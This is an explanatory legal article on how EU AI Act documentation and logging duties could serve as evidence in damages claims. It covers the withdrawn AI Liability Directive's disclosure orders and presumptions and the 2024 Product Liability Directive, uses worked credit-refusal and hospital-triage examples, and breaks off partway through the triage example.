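# EU AI Act documentation and logging duties as evidence in liability claims

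## The records the AI Act requires and who may see them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties concern high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, or in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. For example, a software house that sells a tool for ranking CVs is a provider, and the employer that buys the tool is a deployer.

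Both have to keep records, chiefly so that authorities can supervise them. These records may also be the best evidence for someone who sues for compensation after being harmed by a system, but the Act gives that person almost no access to them. The record-keeping duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products but left most of their wording unchanged.

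### The problem of proof

A person seeking compensation for harm can usually sue on one of two grounds. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. Under product liability, the claimant sues the manufacturer and must prove that the product was defective, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU has had uniform rules on product liability since 1985, while fault-based liability is mostly a matter of national law. On either ground, the claimant normally bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence leaves the court undecided on any element.

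A law can lighten that burden with a rebuttable presumption. Once the claimant has shown one fact, the court takes another as proved unless the defendant disproves it. In German law, for example, if a patient proves a gross treatment error, the doctor has to prove that the error did not cause the injury.

AI makes the ordinary burden of proof heavier. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says it is often impossible to find out why a system made a particular decision, and gives hiring and public benefits as examples. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the Commission, gives an example of physical injury in which a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have skipped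 an update, an employee may have overloaded it, a hacker may have taken it over, or teenagers may have jumped on it. Each explanation leads to a different defendant, but the pedestrian saw only the collision. The retailer and the manufacturer hold the update history, load data and access records that could distinguish between the explanations.

### The 2019 proposal: "logging by design"

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies noted that the technology causing this difficulty could also help reduce it, because digital devices can record their own operation in far more detail than older machines. It therefore proposed requiring producers to build in a means of recording, which it called logging by design, wherever the information is "typically essential for establishing whether a risk of the technology materialised". The duty would apply only where proportionate, given its technical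 feasibility and cost, other ways of getting the information, the size of the risk, and the rights of third parties.

Self-driving cars easily meet that test because accidents are frequent and severe, the vehicles are already expensive, and investigators can use the data to reconstruct a crash that nobody could otherwise explain. An AI-equipped doll does not meet it, because the log would have to include a child's conversations, and better security is the way to address the risk of a stranger hacking the doll. Where logging was appropriate, the group wanted logs that no interested party could manipulate and wanted the victim to receive the data in readable form.

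It also said that if the logged information did not exist, or the defendant refused reasonable access to it, the court should presume that the condition of liability the information would have proved was fulfilled. In the group's example, two self-driving cars collide at a point where they would normally exchange signals about which goes first. The injured party sues the owner of the other car, who refuses to disclose its log. The court then presumes that her car signalled the other to go ahead but went first anyway. If her car never logged such data, the same presumption applies, but she can recover from the manufacturer what she pays. The presumption covers only what the missing record would have proved, and the claimant still has to prove everything else, including the damage.

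A second proposal was that where a company had broken a safety rule, the burden of proof on causation, fault or defect should shift to the company, provided the damage was of a kind the rule was meant to prevent. This protective-purpose condition is very important for later legislation. Suppose a hacker enters a home network in a way typical of insecure household devices, and the victim shows that a connected kettle failed a mandatory cybersecurity rule. The kettle's maker would then have to prove that some other device let the hacker in. The experts also considered a presumption in favour of companies that complied with the rules. They rejected it because the technology changes faster than the rules, and providers should have to react to new threats before a regulator does.

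Outside these two situations, the group left the burden of proving causation with the victim, but would have let courts ease that burden after considering factors such as how traceable the system's processes were and how accessible its data was. The group's recommendations were not binding. The AI Act, adopted five years later, contains a duty to log but has no equivalent of the victim's access or the presumption.

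### What each record contains

| Record | Who owes it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18) |
| Logs (Article 12) | Provider builds in the recording; provider and deployer each keep the logs under their control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) |
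| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider, to the deployer | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Notice that AI is in use (Articles 50 and 26) | Provider or deployer, to the person concerned | No period set |

**Technical documentation** is the most detailed of these records. The provider has to draw it up before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's purpose and architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and preparation of the training data, the human oversight measures, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. It must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and the system's accuracy on the groups of people it is meant for. If the file shows that the provider of a hiring tool measured worse results for older candidates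 and sold the tool unchanged, a rejected job applicant has evidence of carelessness. The lack of any such measurement also helps the applicant, because it suggests that nobody checked for a difference.

The provider writes the technical documentation itself, about the system in general and mostly before any harm occurs. The documentation can show that a weakness existed and that the provider knew of it, but not that the weakness affected the system on the day of the harm. Some files will also contain little detail. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", the next size up, may supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified form that the Commission is to design. A provider that judges its Annex III system to pose no significant risk can leave the high-risk regime and then needs to document only that assessment. A provider may also lack some of the information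 it is required to document. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to examine a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the company building the hiring system may struggle to get from the model's supplier the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance.

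**Logs** relate more directly to the event itself. Article 12, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include proving what happened to a particular person. The 2019 experts had instead started with the information needed to establish whether a risk had materialised.

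The difference does not matter when a surgical robot logs its own malfunctions, because that log is equally useful to the manufacturer for monitoring and to the patient's lawyer. It matters more when the system ran normally and the complaint is about the result, as when a CV-screening tool ranks one applicant low among thousands. The provider decides which events are relevant to monitoring, so the log may not include that ranking.

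Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. The logs must show when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Someone whom police stopped after a false match could reconstruct most of the incident from such a log, but borrowers and patients have no guarantee that the logs of systems used in their cases will contain comparable detail.

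Even a full technical log may not record how people used and oversaw the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, observes that current logging typically covers inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. In a fault claim against an employer, the claimant wants to know whether a recruiter read the application or simply accepted the ranking, and the log may not show this. Whether logs can establish causation at all is a harder question.

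**Instructions for use** must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that create risks, the oversight it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow them, so a court can use them to assess the conduct of both the provider and the deployer. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies described such a case, in which an autopilot with a new AI element can, in very rare conditions, crash the plane unless the pilot switches it off. The manufacturer has to warn the airline, and the airline has to train its pilots. Suspicion shifts to the airline if the instructions contain the warning, but the manufacturer has the harder case to answer if they omit a danger recorded in its own file.

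**Notices** prove much less, but a claim may depend on them because people who don't know a system was involved won't ask for its logs. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots, so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes. Article 50 does little for loan applicants, who usually never interact with the scoring system, but Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes or assists in decisions about them. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (European Commission, *Article 26*). A missing notice breaches the Act but rarely causes the claimant's loss.

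### Gaps in retention and coverage

The ten-year period for keeping documentation outlasts most disputes, but the six-month minimum for logs does not. People commonly have years to bring a damages claim, and an applicant may learn only after many months that other candidates of the same background also failed. By then the company may have lawfully deleted the logs. Other law, particularly data protection law, can override even the six-month minimum, as the wording on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page shows. The reference in Article 12(1) to the system's lifetime does not extend the storage period, because it concerns only the ability to record logs.

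The other weak point is that each party has to keep only the logs "under its control". If an employer deploys a system that runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold no logs, and a claimant who sues only the employer may not get the evidence.

The Act's documentation and logging duties also cover a little less than they did. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the Act's direct regime. The Commission must write matching requirements, including logging, into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and a factory worker injured by an AI-controlled machine will depend on those instead. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit the documentation and logging duties where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.

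### Who may see the records

Authorities can see nearly all of these records. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority, on a reasoned request, all the documentation necessary to demonstrate conformity and access to the logs the provider controls. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale, full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data where their tasks require it. They can also obtain source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and other testing and auditing methods have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

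Few of these records reach claimants. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including those integrated into very large online platforms. For the systems it supervises, the 2026 amendment adds that information the office collects with its investigative powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". However, the office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the names of the parties and the main content. A published decision could give an injured person a valuable lead, but not the underlying documents. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when their mandate requires it, under the same duty of confidentiality.

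Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that an individual can complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement. Article 85 creates this right but does not let the complainant see what the authority finds. The public EU database of high-risk systems will hold the instructions for use of many Annex III systems. People have to rely on Article 86 for anything about their own case.

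Article 86, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) says an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation.

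Many injured people cannot use the right in Article 86. It covers only Annex III systems, so a patient injured by a surgical robot cannot invoke it, and it excludes critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. Physical accidents also seldom involve a "decision" about the victim. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, doubts that it will add much to the similar right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One advantage of Article 86 is that a person can invoke it even where a human made the final choice, whereas the GDPR right concerns decisions taken solely by automated means.

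According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging and documentation duties that could support an explanation apply only later. A deployer might argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, because the classification rules in Article 6 have also been postponed. The legal text does not clearly settle the point.

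Even when the Article 86 right to an explanation applies, the deployer has to give an explanation in its own words but does not have to hand over the log. The provider, which holds the test reports, owes the person nothing under that article. A claimant who wants the records has to ask a court, and the AI Act does not empower courts to order their disclosure.

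## The 2022 proposal to let claimants reach those records

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* would have let courts give injured people access to the records the AI Act requires. The Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, and withdrew it in 2025. The Commission explained in recital 16, one of the introductory paragraphs that set out an EU law's purpose, that the AI Act itself gives injured people no right to see those records. The prospect of disclosure was also meant to give companies another reason to keep the records properly.

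The proposal covered fault-based claims outside contract. It created no new right to compensation. Claimants would still sue under national law, which defines fault and damage, and the directive would change only how they could prove their case. A parallel proposal covered product liability claims. Nannini (2025) points out in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the product liability proposal excluded discrimination and privacy violations, so people harmed in those ways depended on the fault-based one.

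Whether a claimant can use the directive therefore depends heavily on the legal ground they choose. Li and Schütte give the example of a self-driving car in Germany in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. A vehicle's keeper there is liable for accidents even without fault. A victim who relies on that rule cannot use the directive, but one who sues the same keeper for negligence can. In France, a contract between the two parties generally rules out a claim of this kind, so the directive would do little for customers injured by a company they have a contract with.

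### Disclosure orders

Article 3 allows disclosure orders only for high-risk AI systems. In recitals 18 and 19, the European Commission explained that only the operators of those systems must keep such records, and that a wider rule would push makers of low-risk systems to document just as much. For the same reason, a court can order disclosure only from someone with duties under the AI Act, chiefly the provider or the deployer (called the "user" in the proposal).

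Under the proposal, a person who has not yet sued could ask a court to order disclosure of the evidence. Nannini reports that Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania said they had no comparable procedure. The applicant would first have to ask the company for the evidence and be refused. The company would face no penalty for refusing at this stage. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, contrasts this with discrimination law, where the EU Court of Justice has held that a defendant's refusal to give information may count against it in court. He accepts the difference because the applicant could then ask a judge for the evidence.

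The applicant must also present facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of a claim for damages". As Article 3(1) is worded, a claimant who has already sued need not meet either condition.

The court can then order the company to hand over only what is necessary and proportionate, for example the part of a training data set that would show a breach of the AI Act. It has to weigh the company's interest in its trade secrets, but it can still order their disclosure and restrict access to the documents and hearings to a small number of people. The company must have some way to challenge the order.

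A court can also order a company to preserve evidence, which matters for logs because the AI Act may let companies delete them after six months. However, under Article 3(3) only a "claimant" can request this order, and the directive defines a claimant as someone who has already brought a claim. A person still deciding whether to sue can ask for disclosure but, on that wording, cannot ask the court to stop the company from deleting the logs.

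Sometimes the defendant does not hold the evidence. In an example from Li and Schütte, a patient sues a hospital for failing to supervise an AI diagnostic tool, then discovers that the tool's provider has the logs. Under the proposal, the court could order the provider to disclose them once the patient had made all proportionate attempts to get them from the hospital. This would have helped claimants because the AI Act requires each company to keep only the logs under its own control.

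If a defendant disobeys an order to disclose or preserve evidence, Article 3(5) requires the court to presume that the defendant breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant can rebut this presumption. Li and Schütte object that it does not affect third parties or companies that nobody has sued yet. National courts have other ways to enforce their orders, so Li and Schütte go too far in concluding that these parties have no incentive to comply. But those ways can be slow and expensive for claimants, which is why the Commission added the presumption for defendants.

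A more serious gap is that the proposal does not cover records that were never made. Article 3 applies only to evidence at the company's "disposal", whereas the 2019 expert group's presumption also covered missing logs. Under the 2022 text, a provider that never measured its system's accuracy for women has nothing to disclose, so it does not violate a disclosure order. Hacker would extend the duty to evidence that the company is legally required to have, so this provider would have to produce the missing measurements during the case.

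### The presumption of causation

In a case about AI, proving causation involves two links, one from the breach to the system's output and one from the output to the damage. Article 4 lets the court presume the first link if three conditions hold:

1. The defendant breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The claimant can prove the breach, or the court can presume it under Article 3(5).
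2. In the circumstances, it is reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output.
3. The claimant has proved that the output caused the damage.

The first condition is the protective-purpose test that the expert group proposed in 2019. The second is easy to meet if, for example, a safety rule confines a system to a certain area and the accident happens while the deployer is running it elsewhere. The defendant can still rebut the presumption by showing that the breach could not have caused the damage.

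Where the claimant sues the provider of a high-risk system, only five kinds of breach count:

- training, validation or testing data that fail the AI Act's quality criteria
- a design that is not transparent enough for deployers
- a design that does not allow effective human oversight
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity
- failure to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system immediately

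The deployer breaches listed in Article 4(3) are failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, failing to suspend it where appropriate, and feeding it irrelevant input data. Under Recital 26, breaches of other duties may also count for deployers, but not for providers.

The list for providers omits the duties to draw up technical documentation and to build in logging. The European Commission gave its reasons in recitals 22 and 25, using the example of a provider that fails to file required documents with an authority. The Commission argued that such a rule does not directly protect anyone from physical injury, and that breaking it is not reasonably likely to change what the system does. This is convincing for filing and registration, but less so for the documentation itself. A provider that has to write down test results for each group of users may find a weakness before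 the system goes on sale that it might otherwise miss. Hacker considers it wrong to leave Article 11, the documentation duty, off the list.

Good records can even help a defendant avoid the presumption. Under Article 4(4), the court must not apply it in a case about a high-risk system if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. Recital 27 gives the AI Act's documentation and logs as an example of such evidence. It is unclear whether "expertise" includes an expert whom the claimant would have to hire. Hacker thinks the directive's aim of sparing claimants unnecessary expense counts against that reading.

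The European Commission expected this exception to encourage companies to document their systems and disclose the records. The incentive works well once a record exists. For example, a provider might have trained its system on poor data and documented that data. If it discloses the file, the claimant can probably prove the breach, but the provider can argue that she now has what she needs to prove causation too. If it defies the court's disclosure order, the court presumes the breach and may then presume causation as well.

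The incentive to create the record is weaker. A provider that documented nothing cannot use the exception, but it has no file that would prove its breach, and it does not face the presumption for disobeying an order. A provider with a bad system might therefore do better in the civil case if it kept no records. The main deterrent would be the penalties that authorities can impose under the AI Act.

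### Example: an automated credit refusal

Hacker illustrates the proposal with a bank whose face recognition software mistakes a customer for a robber and freezes her account. The developer and the bank both knew that women appeared in only 25% of the training images. A similar problem can arise in credit scoring, which the AI Act lists as high-risk. Suppose a woman pays a deposit on a flat and applies for a mortgage. The bank's scoring system, which its developer trained mostly on loans to men, automatically rejects her, and she loses the deposit.

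She asks the provider and the bank for information about the system, and both refuse. She then applies to a court with the letter rejecting her application, her salary records, and a statement from a male colleague who has the same income and debts and whose application the bank accepted. If the judge finds her claim plausible, the judge can order the provider to disclose the sections of the technical documentation on training data and accuracy for women, and the bank to disclose the log of her application.

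If the provider complies with the order, she will probably need an expert to show that the data breached the AI Act's quality criteria. If she has already sued the provider and it disobeys the order, the court presumes that breach. She then has to satisfy the court that the data rules were meant to prevent her kind of damage. This should be fairly easy for discrimination, because the directive includes protecting fundamental rights among the purposes of a duty of care. It may be harder for the lost deposit, since national fault-based liability laws often limit compensation for purely financial loss.

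The hardest question for a rejected applicant is whether a system trained on balanced data would have accepted her. Proof of biased data does not settle this, because even a good system makes mistakes. Article 4 presumes causation, so the provider has to show that the bias made no difference, perhaps by retraining the system on balanced data and showing that it still rejects her because of her debts.

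| Question | Position under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Did the training data breach the AI Act? | She proves it, unless the provider disobeys a disclosure order |
| Did the bias lead to the refusal? | The court presumes it if this is reasonably likely, and the provider can rebut it |
| Did the refusal cause her loss? | She proves it, for example by showing that no other bank would have lent in time |
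| How large was the loss? | She proves it |
| Was the provider at fault in the sense of national law? | She proves any further element, such as personal blame, that national law requires |

A claim against the bank would be harder. Suppose the instructions required the bank to have an employee check borderline refusals, and nobody did. Hacker points out that such a check happens after the system produces its output. Since the presumption connects the breach only to the output, the bank can reply that the score would have been the same anyway. The applicant would have to prove, without the presumption, that an employee would have overruled the score.

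She might lose the directive's help altogether if a loan officer read the score before rejecting her. Recital 15 excludes damage caused by "a human assessment followed by a human act or omission" where the system only gave advice. The European Commission reasoned that the damage can then be traced to a person, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. Hacker disagrees, because the claimant would have to show how the officer should have monitored and overridden a complex system. He also notes that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the exclusion could cover a large share of the cases the Commission wrote the directive for. A bank could even have an employee approve every score without reading it so that the exclusion applies.

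Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests a way around the exclusion, based on the EU Court of Justice's ruling on the German credit agency Schufa. If the system's advice substantially shaped the officer's decision, a court could hold that the human assessment did not cause the damage. That argument fits the credit example well, but a court would have had to extend a ruling on profiling to liability law.

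### Why the Commission rejected a full reversal

A full reversal of the burden of proof would have required the company to disprove fault or causation from the start. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) describes rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool" and warns that a reversal would expose companies to higher liability risks and might hamper innovation. National courts were already familiar with such presumptions, so they would fit into 27 different legal systems. In the public consultation, with 233 responses, businesses cautioned against a complete shift of the burden, while citizens and consumer organisations strongly supported easing it and wanted liability without fault. The Commission planned to reconsider liability without fault, possibly with compulsory insurance, five years after the directive took effect in national law.

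There was little evidence to support this choice. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), an internal review of the draft impact assessment, told the responsible department to explain why it had not considered a complete reversal, an option the board attributed to the European Parliament. The draft estimated that easing the burden of proof would save victims about €2,000 per case and cost companies between €200 and €1,600, mostly for technical experts. It also expected liability insurance premiums across the EU to rise by €5 million to €16 million a year. The board questioned the credibility of these estimates, and the draft acknowledged that there were no statistics on damage caused by these products or on how often victims won. The Commission therefore had little basis for estimating how much more a full reversal would have cost.

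Some critics thought the proposal already went too far. *AI Liability*, a policy brief from the German think tank cep, argues that the presumption of causation amounts to reversing the burden of proof and doubts that the EU had the power to adopt it. The presumption does reverse the burden, but only for one link in the causal chain and only once the claimant has met the three conditions. The brief welcomes disclosure because it could prevent futile lawsuits.

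### Criticism of the design

Most academic critics thought the proposal did too little for claimants. Their first concern was that a person may need the company's records to pass the plausibility test. Hacker compares the test with discrimination law, where claimants must present facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts, and often fail to. He would require only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, and would keep the stricter test for competitors who might be seeking trade secrets. Li and Schütte think even involvement could be hard to prove, because a person may need the records to show that AI caused the damage at all.

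The text partly answers this. Article 3 refers to a system "suspected of having caused damage", which is much less than proof, and many people would learn from the AI Act's notices that a system had played a part in a decision. Some threshold is also needed to protect companies from speculative requests, as Hacker accepts. Courts would have decided how high to set it in practice, and a judge who demanded statistical evidence of bias would have shut out most rejected borrowers.

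The records are also hard to use once disclosed. Hacker observes that the AI Act's documentation is written for engineers and regulators. A claimant has to pay an expert to read it before knowing whether it contains anything useful. Courts could not have solved this by ordering more disclosure. Hacker wants companies to provide information that a lawyer experienced in technology could understand.

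Another objection is that the directive does not define fault. In some countries a breach of duty is enough, while others also require personal blame. Li and Schütte conclude that a breach presumed under Article 3(5) could trigger the presumption of causation without establishing fault for the claim as a whole. People harmed by the same system could then get different results in different countries. The Commission left fault undefined because national definitions vary so much that a common one would have been far harder to agree on. Member states were also free to adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

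Hacker thinks the biggest problem is that disclosure is limited to high-risk systems. The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their risk to society, whereas liability law deals with harm to individuals. If a system seriously harms five people in a country of a million, lawmakers may reasonably leave it off the high-risk list, but those five people still need evidence. Self-driving cars, for example, can kill people, yet the AI Act exempts them from its main high-risk duties.

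The Commission could reply that a disclosure order is of little use where nobody had to keep records, and that the causation presumption was not confined to high-risk systems. For other systems, Article 4(5) applied the presumption if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Member states could probably have extended disclosure to those systems too. Li and Schütte warn that this would have pushed providers of those systems to keep logs as a precaution, a burden the AI Act had deliberately spared them.

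## The 2024 Product Liability Directive: disclosure and presumed defects

Unlike the AI Liability Directive, the 2022 product liability proposal became law. Parliament voted for it in March 2024 and the Council in October 2024, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* page. The resulting Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which provide for neither disclosure orders nor presumptions of defect. An AI system sold earlier may come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially, because recital 40 treats the changed system as entering the market at that moment.

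The directive's disclosure rule covers all products, not just high-risk AI systems. But only people who have suffered certain kinds of damage can use it, and they can use it against certain companies but not others.

### Who is liable, and for what

Software now counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Under recital 13, the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. This helps claimants, because the company they sue also has to write the technical documentation. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer instead, but an importer's own files may hold little more than instructions and certificates.

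A deployer is normally not liable under the directive. It counts as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system and puts the result into service. A hospital that retrains a purchased system on its own patients' data could therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or the law requires. Proving a defect overlaps with proving fault because, as Wagner (2024) points out in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, courts assessing a defect also consider whether the manufacturer could have foreseen and prevented the harm. A test report that revealed a danger before sale is therefore useful evidence in both product liability and fault-based claims.

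Only three types of damage count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The injured person can also recover financial losses that result from this damage, such as lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not create liability by themselves, so the woman who lost her deposit after an automated credit refusal has no claim under this directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

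Wagner defends these limits. He argues that to decide whether a chatbot has violated someone's privacy or dignity, a court has to weigh that person's rights against freedom of expression, which the concept of a product defect does not allow. His argument is weaker for credit scoring and recruitment, where free speech is rarely at stake and discrimination law already supplies a standard. He also argues that the AI Liability Directive was needed only for the harms that product liability excludes. If he is right, its withdrawal hurt the people whom most Annex III systems are likely to harm. The Product Liability Directive is more useful to people injured by medical devices or by the few Annex III systems that affect physical safety.

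### Disclosure under Article 9

A claimant who has already sued can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. According to the German government's bill to implement the directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a coherent account of the claim will usually be enough if concrete indications give it some probability.

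As in the 2022 proposal on fault, the court may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and must consider trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are reasonable. This partly answers Hacker's complaint that only engineers and regulators can use the AI Act's documentation. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that preparing such material for non-specialist judges will be slow and expensive and may expose trade secrets.

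Under recital 42, disclosure includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying available evidence. The German government traces this to *PACCAR*, a 2022 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, and extends it to knowledge and data under the defendant's control. A provider with error reports from 40 hospitals might have to sort them by the patients' sex and symptoms. But it probably doesn't have to run accuracy tests it had not done before the lawsuit, because testing goes beyond compiling available evidence.

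Recital 43 leaves several matters to national law, including disclosure before a lawsuit, disclosure by third parties, how specific a request must be, and sanctions for disobeying an order. The German bill allows disclosure only once a lawsuit is pending, so the claimant must bear the cost and risk of suing before learning whether the records support the claim. Article 9 does not include the AI Liability Directive's pre-trial requests or preservation orders.

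The rule on third parties matters most for logs. If the deployer keeps them and the claimant sues only the provider, Article 9 does not require their disclosure. The claimant could argue that the logs are at the provider's disposal because its contract allows it to retrieve them, but the directive does not define "disposal". The claimant could also sue the deployer for negligence, though it is doubtful that Article 9 covers such a claim. The German government estimates that disclosure orders will cost the courts of the federal states about €35,000 a year and companies €26,000, which suggests that it does not expect many.

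### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 eases the claimant's burden of proof in five situations, and the defendant can rebut each presumption.

| What the claimant has to establish | What the court presumes | How the defendant might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | Prove by other evidence that the product was safe |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Prove that the breach did not make the product unsafe |
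| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | Prove that something outside the product caused the malfunction |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Prove another cause, such as an existing illness |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Show that proof was not so difficult, or that the product was safe or did not cause the damage |

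The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A surgical robot whose arm suddenly swings sideways would be comparable. The manufacturer could defend itself with a log showing that the arm followed the surgeon's command, but without a log it may be unable to answer the claim.

The rule on excessive difficulty is the one most clearly written with AI in mind. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and cases in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it. The German government regards this rule as a lower standard of proof rather than a true presumption, because the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. A claimant who can show only that the system is complicated will therefore lose. The directive does not specify how likely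 the defect or causal link must be.

The German federal government also reads the presumptions of causation as covering only the link between the defect and the injury. The claimant has to prove in the ordinary way that the injury caused losses such as lost earnings.

### When the logs or documents do not exist

The presumption for non-disclosure does not apply to logs that were never created, as was also the case under the 2022 proposal on fault. The claimant may instead rely on the breach of a mandatory safety requirement, but whether this works depends on why the logs are missing.

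The claimant's case is strongest if the system was never able to record logs. Recital 46 extends the presumption of defectiveness to products that lack legally required "means to log information about the operation of the product", which Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have. The Bundesregierung repeats the example in its reasoning. Bird & Bird goes further and says that non-compliance with AI Act obligations in general could trigger the presumption.

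A narrower reading rests on the protective-purpose condition in Article 10(2)(b), which a recital can help interpret but cannot override. On this reading, breaching a logging duty does not meet the condition, because a log records an accident but does not prevent it. The Commission reasoned similarly in 2022 when it left logging off its list of provider breaches.

This argument is incomplete because logs are also meant to reveal risks, so that the provider can correct the system before it injures anyone else. The lawmakers also used missing logging equipment as their example when explaining this presumption. The broader reading is therefore more convincing when a system that cannot log causes a physical injury, although the courts have not yet decided the point.

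A system that logged properly does not become non-compliant when somebody erases the files, because Article 12 sets a requirement for the system, whereas Articles 19 and 26(6) oblige companies to retain what it records. If a hospital deletes the logs too early, there is even less reason to presume a defect in the provider's product. A provider that destroys logs after a court has ordered their disclosure should face the presumption for non-disclosure, since it had the evidence when the duty arose. If it deleted them lawfully before the lawsuit, neither presumption applies. The claimant can still use the loss of the logs to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but needs other evidence that a defect is likely.

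Incomplete technical documentation falls between these cases. The AI Act lists documentation alongside logging among the requirements for high-risk systems, so a claimant can argue that a system without it does not comply. But recital 46 mentions only logging, and a missing signature on a test report does not make a system dangerous. If the file contains no accuracy tests because nobody carried them out, the claimant would do better to allege a breach of the rules on accuracy or risk management, which protect health and safety much more directly.

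A claimant who benefits from a presumption of defect may still fail to prove causation. The court presumes a causal link if the damage is "typically consistent with the defect in question", but no injury is typical of a missing log. The claimant would have to identify the system's actual weakness or show that a causal link is likely and excessively difficult to prove. The 2019 expert group's proposal would avoid this problem by letting the court presume whatever the missing log would have proved.

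### Example: a hospital triage system

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor, a use listed in Annex III. The provider puts the system on the market in January 2029, when the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act's logging duties both apply. In March 2029, a woman having a heart attack arrives with nausea and back pain. The system gives her a low priority, and a nurse accepts the ranking. She waits four hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

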